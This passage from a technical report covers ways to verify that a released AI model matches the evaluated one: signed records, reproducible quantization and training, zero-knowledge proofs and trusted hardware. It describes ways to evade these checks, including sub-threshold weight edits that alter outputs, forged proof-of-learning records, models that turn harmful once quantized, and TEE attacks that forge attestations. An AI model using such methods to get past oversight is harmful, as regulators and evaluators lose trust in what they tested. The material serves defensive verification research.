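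Rounding is another difficulty. Computers store weights with limited precision, so adding the update to the original matrix introduces tiny errors that have no low-rank pattern. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one would then give a rank far above 8. The verifier could instead find the closest rank-8 matrix to the difference and allow a small remainder. Alternatively, the developer could keep the adapter as a separate file, so that its dimensions show its rank. The record would then have to bind the adapter to the original weights, which Spoczynski and Melara identify as a special requirement of such adapters.

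Quantization creates the largest problem for limits on distance. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve and an 8-bit format covers four standard deviations on either side of the average. Rounding then moves the weights by about 0.9% of their overall size, more than twice as far as both rounds of fine-tuning in the example. With 4 bits, the same calculation gives about 15%. A single limit loose enough for 4-bit quantization would allow far more fine-tuning than the developer in the example did, so it makes sense to set separate limits for training and quantization. These distances measure how far the weights move, not whether the resulting change in behaviour is harmless.

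The distance between two checkpoints can't alone establish that one descends from the other. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a paper on tracing model ancestry, notes that distance can detect a derived checkpoint only while it remains close to the original, and that similarity does not by itself prove that one model inherited its weights from another. The chain of entries in a signed record adds an explicit claim about which checkpoint came from which.

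### What existing tools record

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the common format for signing models, and Sigstore can establish the identity of every file at both evaluation and release. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity: signing individual models, linking the signatures of related models, and adding structured information that automated policies can check. OMS mainly provides the first. The coalition says the project aims for future releases to support signed accounts of how a model was made.

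SLSA, a software framework for describing how a program was built, covers individual steps, and developers have begun to use it for fine-tuning. Combined with in-toto's rules about who performs each step, it could supply much of the chain of signed records. But both were designed for ordinary software, so neither includes a way to measure how much a model has changed.

Atlas comes closer to a complete record. Its software logs changes to weights, settings and data while a step runs, signs the result and includes the hashes of the entries for every input. In preliminary tests by Spoczynski and colleagues, it added less than 8% to training time. The tests involved fine-tuning two models, BERT (a small language model from 2018) and one for ranking search results, so the figure may not hold for a frontier model trained on thousands of chips. Atlas also doesn't check whether a change is small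 enough, only whether files match their expected values.

Sharif's proposal does limit changes to the weights, but only for quantization. Each entry lists the largest error and the mean squared error for every layer, and verifiers should reject a model that exceeds the threshold for its quantization method. Even simple arithmetic can expose a mistake in these figures. The sample entry lists a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003 for the same layer. The mean squared error can't be larger than the square of the largest error, which is 0.00000144, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. This is harmless in an illustration, but in a real record it would give a verifier good reason to question the entry.

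The proposed chain runs from training data to weights, a quantized copy, deployment and individual outputs. It has no separate entry for fine-tuning a model that evaluators have already tested, which is the step that matters most here. Sharif submitted the document as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, in March 2026, and the draft expired on 2 October.

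*Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023), which comes from outside security, is the best tool for seeing what changed in a model. It extends Git to treat a model as a collection of weight matrices and other parameter groups instead of one opaque file. When two versions differ, it lists the added, removed and modified groups. It also records whether each update is dense (changing the whole group), sparse (changing a few weights) or low-rank.

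Git-Theta's developers tested it on T0 3B, a language model with about three billion weights. Ordinary Git storage for large files needed 11.4 gigabytes for every new version. With Git-Theta, a version fine-tuned with LoRA took only 0.27 gigabytes, while versions with full fine-tuning took more than 10. Someone who saw only the file sizes could have told the two kinds of training apart. Git-Theta was slower, taking almost eight minutes to add the LoRA version instead of two and a half. It keeps its descriptions as text files in Git, so a programmer's signature on a commit would cover them too.

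Git-Theta also uses an uncommon kind of hash, which usually gives the same result for two groups of weights that are almost identical. Kandpal and colleagues set theirs to ignore only differences below about 0.00000001, which is enough to absorb rounding noise but far too small to cover fine-tuning. A record using this setting therefore could not show that a fine-tuned release is close to the evaluated model. They caution that even differences this small could alter the model's predictions in a way that matters.

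### Recording efficiency optimizations

A signed record can partly address Scher and Thiergart's doubt about efficiency optimizations. Some optimizations, such as quantization, produce a new file, which the developer can record in an entry with a parent, a child and a limit on the error. Others change the serving software but not the weights, for example by processing several users' requests together. The developer could cover these with a final entry that includes the hash of the serving software and its settings. Sharif's deployment entry does part of this by tying the hash of the deployed weights to a particular installation and its hardware.

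The larger difficulty is the number of variants. Spoczynski and Melara describe a company that might maintain thousands of fine-tuned models, several quantized copies, regional adaptations and experimental versions for comparing users' reactions. A single released model may therefore consist of many related files, and a complete record would have to trace each one back to the evaluated model. They estimate that hashing 10,000 50-gigabyte variants on ordinary processors would take 50 to 100 hours.

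One proposal is to hash the variants on the graphics processors that already run the models, and to skip whatever has not changed. If the developer alters one matrix, the software recomputes only that matrix's hash and the hashes above it in the Merkle tree. This works well for adapters and versions that share most of their files, but it saves little computation after full fine-tuning or quantization, which alter nearly every matrix.

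Hashing a model is easier than deciding which changes should require a new evaluation. Engineers often change serving software, so a strict policy could require one after a routine update. A looser policy could allow any software change that doesn't alter the weights, but it would miss changes to the system prompt and filters that affect what users see.

### Showing a limit without revealing the model

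A developer may agree to a limit on change and still refuse to show outsiders its weights, data or methods. Even the log entries could reveal a good deal to competitors. The developer could publish only the hashes of its entries and show the contents to a regulator. It could also arrange the fields of an entry in a Merkle tree and reveal some of them, such as the number of updates, while hiding the rest. It would have to mix a long random number into each field before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise guess the hidden values. If a field held a number between 1 and 1,000, for example, they could hash every possibility and look for a match.

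Adding a random number in this way produces a commitment, whose contents the developer can't later change and nobody else can read. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) uses commitments to prove limits on changes to the weights. The developer commits to the evaluated weights W₀ and the released weights W₁, then produces a proof that W₁ − W₀ satisfies a stated limit on distance, rank or the number of weights changed. Anyone can check the proof against the two commitments. A developer whose model breaks the limit has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. The proof is also zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing except that the limit holds.

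Such a proof would make part of the record unnecessary. If a policy limits only the total difference between the two models, the verifier doesn't need to know which steps were taken between them or how many. She needs the chain only if the policy limits steps or resources. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) addresses those limits with a proof that a model came from a public starting model through an approved training procedure and a committed dataset. The evaluated version of a commercial model is rarely public, so a developer would need to adapt the method to start from a commitment instead.

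A cruder option is to let a trusted inspector into the developer's data centre to subtract one checkpoint from the other. The inspector would need to see both sets of weights but could report only a single number. Scher and Thiergart discuss inspectors and jointly trusted data centres for evaluations in general, and note that inspectors with access to code create privacy and security risks.

Whatever the method, a developer could produce a valid proof about two models that nobody uses, so an outsider has to check both ends of the record. At the start, the evaluators must know that the hash or commitment belongs to the model they are testing. This is simple if they hold the model's files, but most evaluators work through the developer's own servers and never see them. At the end, someone must confirm that the developer serves the model named in the last entry.

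Evaluators may also suspect that a developer fine-tuned the model on their test questions, which would raise its scores without improving its abilities. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers commit to their training data in a form that lets them later prove whether it contains a particular item, without revealing the others. A developer could then show that no test question appears in its fine-tuning data. However, a reworded question would count as a different item, and the proof covers only the data the developer committed to, which may not be all the data it used.

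## The case for recomputing or proving each step

The signature on a development record shows who vouched for a step, but it doesn't prove that the step produced the file named in the entry. Suppose a developer signs an entry saying it made checkpoint 15bc by quantizing checkpoint 88e2. The developer could have trained 88e2 on unrecorded data before quantizing it, and the signature would still be valid.

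An auditor can check a step directly by repeating it from the recorded inputs and comparing the hash of the result with the hash in the entry. Alternatively, the developer can supply a mathematical proof that the recorded computation produces the recorded file.

Programmers already use reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result matches the distributed program byte for byte. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai note that more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, pass this test. Several recent projects have reproduced model quantization and training bit for bit, although Cesarano and Monperrus hold that nobody can do this for trained models.

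### Rebuilding quantized models

Liu and Tsai measured how many popular quantized models an outsider could rebuild. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. They dropped two that had no weight files and examined one representative file from each of the other 198. To pass, a repository had to disclose everything needed to rebuild its file exactly: the full-precision weights, the version of the quantization software, any calibration file, and the environment used to compile that software, including the compiler and processor type.

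None of the 198 passed, partly because GGUF has no field for the environment. Nineteen of the model cards (the descriptions published with the files) named the software release, but none gave the compiler or processor. The inputs were easier to find, with both the weights and any calibration file obtainable for 148 repositories. That count includes cases where only the declared parent model had public weights. It fell to 111 when a repository had to contain its own full-precision copy.

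A file can sometimes be rebuilt from an incomplete record. Liu and Tsai ran a trial on four repositories from a publisher that discloses more than most. The models had 0.8 to 7 billion weights, and each came in two quantized versions. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they could rebuild one of the eight files.

They then added two settings that the cards left out. The first was the precision of each group of weights. A card might list only "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard mixture of precisions, even when the publisher had changed the precision of some groups. The quantized file's header lists the precisions, so a patient auditor can copy them. The second setting was how the software rounded certain calculations. With both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs and servers, and five matched on an Arm processor in an Apple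 computer.

Two of the three failures on Arm were harmless. Each of those two files differed in a single group of weights, and only in blocks where every weight was zero, because the two kinds of processor had stored different codes for the same zeros. The third file failed on both machines because an older release of the software had adapted to the publisher's processor, and Liu and Tsai never found the right combination.

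### Why the same inputs give different files

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of nearly every operation. A computer that kept only three significant digits could calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 in two ways:

```
separately:  1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, rounds to 5.61;   5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01
fused:       1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 = 0.0088, with one rounding at the end
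```

Many processors can fuse a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, and compilers differ in when they use it. The order of a sum also affects the result. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order from one machine to the next.

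Real processors keep more digits, so the differences are tiny, but quantization can magnify them. Quantization software divides the weights into small blocks and stores each block as a scale and a set of small whole numbers, which are multiplied by the scale to give roughly the original weights. Many versions of the software try several scales and keep the one with the smallest error. When two scales nearly tie, a difference in the last digit can change which one is kept, and that can change the whole numbers as well.

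Liu and Tsai quantized a 1.5-billion-weight model on two kinds of computer with the software's default settings. The resulting files differed between the computers for three of the four quantization types they tried. The fourth type, which didn't search for a scale, produced matching files. When they switched off fused operations, all four types matched. Switching them off had no measurable effect on model quality in the one configuration they checked.

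The calibration file, which holds estimates of how much each weight matters, is harder to recreate. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate it using the same model, sample text and software release as the publisher. None of the 186 sets of importance values matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.006%. When they quantized the model with their own calibration file, 141 of its 335 groups of weights differed from the publisher's. An auditor therefore needs the original file, and the record should include its hash.

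### Why a close match is not enough

Accepting a rebuilt model that nearly matches the published one would be simpler. Liu and Tsai tested whether a statistical comparison could separate honest rounding differences from tampering. In a typical honest rebuild, about 0.2% of the weights differed, and half of those moved by less than 1.4% of the weights' standard deviation. Deliberately changing a stored number by one step moved the weight about twenty times as far. A verifier could therefore count the weights that moved by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

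When calibrated for the range of environments tested, the method caught every model in which at least 0.2% of the weights had been randomly changed. About two million changes in the 1.5-billion-weight model, slightly below that threshold, could be mistaken for rounding differences.

Liu and Tsai made a targeted change that none of their statistics flagged. To choose its next word, the model scores each candidate by comparing its internal state with that word's row of weights. They adjusted the weights in a single row to raise its word's score, keeping every adjustment below the threshold. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method worked on a second prompt but failed on a third, so changing one row isn't always enough. Comparing hashes would have detected the change in all three attempts.

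They therefore recommend rebuilding models exactly wherever possible. Whoever quantizes a model would sign a list of all the inputs, and independent rebuilders would post their results in a public log. Ordinary users would consult the log, where one honest rebuilder's result would be enough to expose a mismatch.

These findings come from files made with one program, llama.cpp, usually by third parties from public weights. The study didn't cover tools that quantize on graphics processors. An AI company quantizing its own closed model controls the software and hardware, so it could record the environment more easily, but outsiders can't repeat the step without the weights.

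Even a perfect rebuild doesn't show that a model is safe. Attackers have prepared full-precision models that behave normally until someone quantizes them. An auditor who repeated the quantization would reproduce the harmful model exactly and report a match. Evaluators who had tested only the full-precision version might also have found nothing wrong.

### Recomputing training

Training is harder to repeat because it consists of many updates, each starting from the result of the last. But if the developer saved checkpoints, the auditor can start from one of them instead of from the beginning, rerun the recorded updates on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. She also needs the code, the random seeds and the running averages that most training methods keep between updates.

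In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a system of this kind for enforcing rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, developers would keep records of how they produced those weights, and inspectors would check the snapshots against the records. Scher and Thiergart include partial reruns among their options for verifying treaties, but the reruns would have to happen in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak secrets. They call such infrastructure "a tall order". A domestic regulator could instead send an inspector to the developer's own data centre.

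Proof-of-learning, a scheme that Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, also relies on replaying training between checkpoints. Because graphics processors rarely repeat a calculation exactly, the verifier accepts a result that is close enough. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues showed how to forge a record that passes, using less computation than honest training. They altered training examples slightly so that an update on them appeared to lead to whichever weights they wanted. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) warns that an approximate check may also miss a few training examples, which can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

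Some researchers have kept the tolerance but tightened it. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol that sets a separate error limit for each operation in the network, based on the properties of computer arithmetic and on measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. Developers can keep their usual fast software under this protocol. However, *Hawkeye* (2026) cautions that a malicious provider might exploit small permitted differences, as Liu and Tsai did when they changed the model's answer about "hot".

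Others have tried to remove the differences in rounding between processors. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh proposed that the developer train at higher precision and log its rounding decisions, so that an auditor with another type of graphics processor could round the same way. The logs take up a lot of storage. *Hawkeye* requires no changes from the developer. An auditor who knows which NVIDIA graphics processor the developer used can reproduce its matrix multiplications bit for bit on a CPU. This worked in every test on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but not all of it.

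The most complete demonstration so far is Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any step of its pre-training on an NVIDIA graphics processor, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and get exactly the same result, bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that always adds numbers in the same order and never fuses a multiplication with an addition. It calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so the number doesn't depend on how the machines divided the work. The training data also arrive in the same order whether the developer uses one machine or fifty. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

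Making Open-1B's training reproducible made it about five times as expensive as it would have been with well-optimized standard software. Gensyn needed almost a month on 48 graphics processors, and its limited budget allowed only a tenth as much training data as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Partly for that reason, Open-1B scores lower on standard benchmarks.

The slowdown from making training reproducible may already be shrinking. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a method that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors, even when the developer changes how many processors share the work. It is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training, but part of the speed presumably comes from storing many numbers in four bits. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end. This is a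 weaker property than Gensyn's, because a deterministic program gives the same results on the same kind of machine but may give different results on other kinds. It would be enough for an inspector working in the developer's own data centre.

Open-1B covers only pre-training, whereas most changes after an evaluation are post-training. Supervised fine-tuning works much like pre-training, so it should be about as easy to replay. Reinforcement learning is harder because the model writes its own training examples, so a full replay must also reproduce the text generation. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation in generated text to software that adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together. Fixing the order solves the problem but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels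 with Tensor Core*. An auditor could instead treat the recorded text as ordinary training data, but she would then have to trust the developer's word that the model wrote it. If the model used web searches or outside graders during training, the record would need their responses too.

A successful replay shows that the recorded data and code produced the recorded weights. It doesn't show that the data were harmless, so someone still has to read them. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit doesn't remove biases from a model, though it lets the auditor see exactly what went into it.

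### How many steps to check

An auditor who can't afford to repeat every step can pick some at random. Suppose the record has N steps, m of them are false, and she checks k. Each check has a chance of 1 − m/N of landing on an honest step, so the chance of missing every false one is about:

```
(1 − m/N)^k

N = 1,000    m = 10    k = 300:    0.99^300 ≈ 0.05
```

If a developer falsified ten of 1,000 steps, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. That figure assumes she might draw the same step twice. If she always picks different steps, the chance rises to about 97%.

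An auditor's chance of catching a false step by checking a random sample depends mainly on the proportion of steps that are false. If 1,000 of 100,000 steps are false, 300 checks give her roughly a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if only one of 1,000 steps is false, 300 checks miss it 70% of the time, and she would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Liu and Tsai reach a similar conclusion about checking parts of a quantized file. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to the total number of blocks divided by the number altered, so spot checks are weakest against small, targeted tampering. A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks of weights. If an attacker altered 100 of them, a verifier would need to rebuild about 810,000 blocks to be 95% sure of finding at least one altered block.

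A dishonest developer may need only one false step, because it could train a model in secret for a week and record the whole change as a single ordinary update. If each entry gave the size of the change to the weights, that update would look suspiciously large. The developer would then have to spread the change over many false steps, and random checks would be more likely to find one. This is a good reason to combine sampling with the distance limits described in the previous section, though the combination wouldn't help against a change as small as the one Liu and Tsai made to a single row.

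The developer must commit to all the checkpoints before the auditor chooses which steps to check. Otherwise it could falsify only the steps she will skip. If the developer keeps a checkpoint only every 100 steps, as Gensyn did, the auditor may have to rerun up to 99 steps to reach the one she picked, so in practice she would check whole stretches between checkpoints.

### Proving a step mathematically

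Recomputing a training step requires someone else to see the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, as it does when used to prove limits on the weights. The developer proves that a training step on committed data turns one committed set of weights into the next.

The proof covers every calculation in the training step. The model first processes an example to make a prediction (the forward pass). It then works backwards through its layers to find how each trainable weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and finally adjusts those weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves all three parts for low-rank fine-tuning.

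The system converts the numbers to integers and does its arithmetic modulo a very large prime. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the developer prove such a sum without the verifier adding it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula. Each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A developer who started with a false total would have a negligible chance of keeping its later answers consistent with random numbers it couldn't predict.

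Some functions in a neural network are awkward to express as sums and products. For these, the developer proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table. Liao and colleagues used tables with 65,536 entries and split larger values into pieces.

These proofs take far longer to produce than the training step itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because it runs for a long time, involves randomness and carries information from one step to the next. One of the earlier systems, Kaizen, proved full training steps for an image model with 10.1 million weights. According to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, it needed almost 15 minutes for each one. More recent systems handle much larger models but prove less about them:

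| System | What one proof covers | Model size | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | One low-rank step on one example | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One low-rank step at 2,048 tokens | – | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

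The times aren't directly comparable because the hardware and the tasks differed. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) remeasured Liao and colleagues' low-rank system. Wang worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent check. Proving a step on a 7-billion-weight model took 38 seconds for a 64-token example and 253 seconds for a 2,048-token one. With 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, it took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor has. Checking a proof took between 12 and 47 seconds, although Liao and colleagues had reported less than four.

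Xia and colleagues describe proving as about a thousand times slower than training, but their measurements give ratios of 5,000 to 11,100. The highest ratio looks doubtful because it implies that an ordinary training step took 0.023 seconds. A step of that size on a 7-billion-weight model needs more than 5 × 10¹³ operations, which would take the graphics processor they used at least 0.17 seconds at its top speed. The proving and training timings may have covered different amounts of work. On this arithmetic alone, a ratio of about a thousand is more believable.

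Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by using a private form of testing instead. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts that text. The computation required doesn't depend on how long the training took, but the proof doesn't show where the model came from. The published times are sums of separately measured operations, not timings of a complete proof.

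Zero-knowledge proofs also have a weakness that recomputation doesn't, because they apply to an integer version of the calculation, whereas developers normally train with floating-point numbers. Unless the developer trains in the arithmetic that the proof uses, the proof will describe a slightly different model from the one the developer has. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that its approximations made the model 2 to 3% worse by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Software errors are another risk. Xia and colleagues found that one public program for proving a model's outputs still accepted proofs after someone had altered the weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim.

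### Is the stretch after evaluation short enough?

Supporters of recomputation can argue that an auditor needs to repeat only the steps that came after the checkpoint the evaluators tested, not the model's whole history. The evaluators had at least a chance to find any flaw already present in that checkpoint.

This argument is very strong for small changes. The two rounds of fine-tuning in the previous section's four-entry record took about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations on a 100-billion-weight model. Repeating them would take one modern graphics processor about 10 hours at the efficiency Donaghy and colleagues measured for standard software, or about 50 hours if reproducible software is five times slower. Pre-training the same model with 10²⁵ operations would take nearly seven million hours, even at the faster speed. The auditor could therefore repeat all 500 fine-tuning updates instead of sampling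 them. Repeating the quantization and file conversion should also take little compute.

Zero-knowledge proofs are much less practical, even here. The low-rank round in that record used 5,000 examples. The slowest time that Liao and colleagues reported was 249 seconds per example, for a model with 13 billion weights on one graphics processor. At that rate, proving the round would take about two weeks. Commitments would take additional time, though the developer could reuse the part that covers the fixed weights. The developer could also divide the work among many processors, but none of these papers gives a time for a language model with 100 billion weights, and the low-rank system doesn't cover the full fine-tuning in the first entry.

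The argument weakens if the developer keeps training on a large scale. Suppose it spends the last ten days before release on reinforcement learning with 10,000 graphics processors. This would use 2.4 million processor-hours, about a third of the pre-training run above. Repeating all of it would take at least another 2.4 million, and checking 300 of every 1,000 steps would still take 720,000 processor-hours. Proving it at a thousand times the compute used for training would be infeasible.

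Developers haven't shown which case is typical. When OpenAI described the late changes to o1 and GPT-5.5 as small, it gave neither the number of updates nor the amount of computation they took. The short-stretch argument would be easy to test if developers published those two numbers for each release.

When rechecking takes too much computation or would expose too much confidential information, the developer's own processors can instead sign a statement of what they ran. Xia and colleagues note that such trusted execution environments are fast, but that outsiders must trust the chip's maker.

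## The case for anchoring the record in trusted hardware

If ordinary software writes a model's development record, anyone who controls that software can make it record a training run that never happened. Some researchers therefore propose having the processor hash the weights and code it loads, then sign the hashes with a key that the developer can't extract. Outsiders would then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the developer's word.

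Someone who receives an audited model can't tell whether its holder altered it after the audit. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the edit problem and suggests a trusted registry of models and audits, with cryptographic evidence that a user's answers come from a registered model.

### From the chip's key to the training code

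A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a computation from the rest of the computer and encrypts its memory. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) says this change eased the memory limits that had made machine learning in TEEs difficult.

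Attestation begins with a secret key inside the chip, for which the manufacturer issues a certificate. As the computer starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before running it. The hash goes into a register, a small store that software can extend but can't overwrite:

```
start:              r₀ = 0
firmware:           r₁ = hash(r₀, hash(firmware))
boot loader:        r₂ = hash(r₁, hash(boot loader))
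operating system:   r₃ = hash(r₂, hash(operating system))
```

Drivers, containers and the training program can follow in the same way. Changing any layer alters its own value and every later one, as in a hash chain. The chip signs the final value together with a random number from the verifier, which prevents anyone from reusing an old statement. The verifier then compares the final value with the one that software she has approved should produce.

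Every layer has a job that the layers above it can't check:

| Layer | What it has to get right |
|---|---|
| Chip | Keep the signing key secret and sign only true measurements |
| Firmware | Switch on the memory protection and measure the boot loader |
| Boot loader | Measure the operating system before starting it |
| Operating system | Load only approved drivers and containers |
| Drivers | Send the work to a genuine, protected graphics processor |
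| Container | Hold exactly the libraries on the approved list |
| Training or serving code | Hash the weights and data, and carry out the recorded step |

Chipmakers sell separate protections for several of these layers. Intel (2026) lists authentication for microcode (the processor's lowest-level instructions), a root of trust for firmware, and checks on the boot software and operating system, as well as TDX. A TEE also reduces the amount of software that must be trusted. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), for example, assumes that the developer controls the entire computer outside the TEE, including its main operating system, and may be hostile.

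A matching hash helps only if the verifier knows what the approved software does. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the software image and the scripts that build it, so that anyone could inspect and rebuild it. A company that wants to keep its training code secret could instead let a trusted reviewer read the code and publish its hash.

### Comparing the evaluated and released models

Scher and Thiergart proposed running the same code and weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE) during evaluation and deployment to establish the model's identity. Schnabl and colleagues worked out the steps for doing this and built a prototype.

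First, the evaluators agree with a regulator on the test code and questions. A TEE starts from the public software image, creates a new encryption key and signs a statement linking the key to the image. The developer and the evaluators each check this statement, then encrypt their files so that only the TEE can read them. This hides the weights from the evaluators and the questions from the developer. The TEE hashes the weights, code and questions, runs the tests, and publishes a signed statement that ties the hashes to the score.

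At release, the developer loads a model into a second TEE, which fetches the published statement. The TEE hashes the model and stops if the result doesn't match the hash in that statement. Otherwise, it answers users' prompts and signs a statement with each answer, naming the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. An outsider checks the signatures, confirms that both TEEs ran approved software, and compares the two hashes.

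The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE without a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without a TEE and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The TEE was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, which is the figure for the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using graphics processors with TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

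They also had to quantize the model to 4 bits to fit it into memory. The quantized copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%, though the two tests used different context sizes. Their design allows a developer to audit the quantized copy, deploy the full model and present the audit as a valid approximation. The TEE can prove that the copy came from the full model, but the 7.5-point gap is a good reason to test the full model too.

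### Signing each change

If the developer changes the model after the evaluation, the TEE also has to cover the steps in between. Suppose the developer runs the first entry of the earlier four-entry record, a round of fine-tuning on formatting, inside a TEE. The signed statement could look like this:

```
software:            approved image and training program
input checkpoint:    3fa9…
training data:       hash of 20,000 examples
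updates:             400
output checkpoint:   c07d…
```

The next job takes c07d as its input, and so on until 61b8, the released model. A verifier follows this chain just as she would follow one the developer had signed.

A developer could no longer slip unrecorded training into the quantization step, because an approved program would sign that entry only if it had made the quantized file from 88e2 itself. The program, rather than the developer, would also record the number of updates. It could also compute and sign the distance between the old and new weights, which would give outsiders a bound on the change without a zero-knowledge proof. Nobody would have to repeat the computation, so rounding differences between machines wouldn't matter.

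The record's value still depends on what the approved program does. If the program secretly added a file of weight changes at the end of each run, the TEE would still sign the result, so somebody has to read the code. The TEE would also sign a run that used harmful training data, and the record would show the correct hash for that data.

The best-known demonstration for fine-tuning is AICert, which the startup Mithril Security built with the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) describe its output as an AI bill of materials, a document that ties a model's weights to the code, data and computation behind them. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. The TPM records hashes of the firmware, boot loader and critical system files when the machine starts, then binds the inputs of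 the fine-tuning job to the resulting weights.

A TPM is more limited than a TEE. It can report which software a machine started, but it doesn't encrypt the machine's memory or isolate the job while it runs. AICert was also an early prototype that no third party had audited. It worked only for fine-tuning, on Microsoft's Azure cloud and with data that anyone could download. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that the project doesn't yet detect poisoned models or datasets, which is more accurate than their claim earlier in the same article that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors.

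Duddu and colleagues use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to back up developers' model card claims about training and test results. In their system, Laminator, one signed statement might tie a model to its training data and another to its accuracy on a test. A verifier who finds the same model hash in both can combine them. She has to trust the chip's maker and whoever certifies facts the chip can't verify, such as where a dataset came from. Laminator ran on SGX, which Intel will phase out in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but Duddu and colleagues say any TEE with isolation and remote attestation would work.

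In their paper on Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 inside Intel's TEEs added less than 10% to the running time. This makes a TEE far more practical than a zero-knowledge proof for any sizeable job.

The largest models need many graphics processors (GPUs) at once. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and NVIDIA's H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory. The H100 has supported confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside TEEs, since 2023, but Schnabl and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the protection did not extend across several GPUs. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google had announced protected cloud machines with H100s in May 2025, for training and running models on clusters. Protecting each machine is not enough, because the weights and intermediate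 results also have to travel safely between processors.

### Where trusted hardware has failed

Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers published several attacks on the TEEs that such a record would rely on. Three needed physical access to the server, and the equipment was cheap:

| Attack | What it broke | Access | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Memory protection in Intel SGX | Physical | About $50 |
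| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Secret keys in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP; NVIDIA's GPU protection | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Attestation in Intel TDX; memory protection in Intel and AMD chips | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | $159 in parts |
| Mior, September 2026 | Memory protection and attestation in AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software | None |

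Forged attestations are the most serious result for a development record. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail could extract attestation keys from some fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a statement about a computation that never took place. The researchers also used stolen keys to run AI workloads with no protection while NVIDIA's checks passed.

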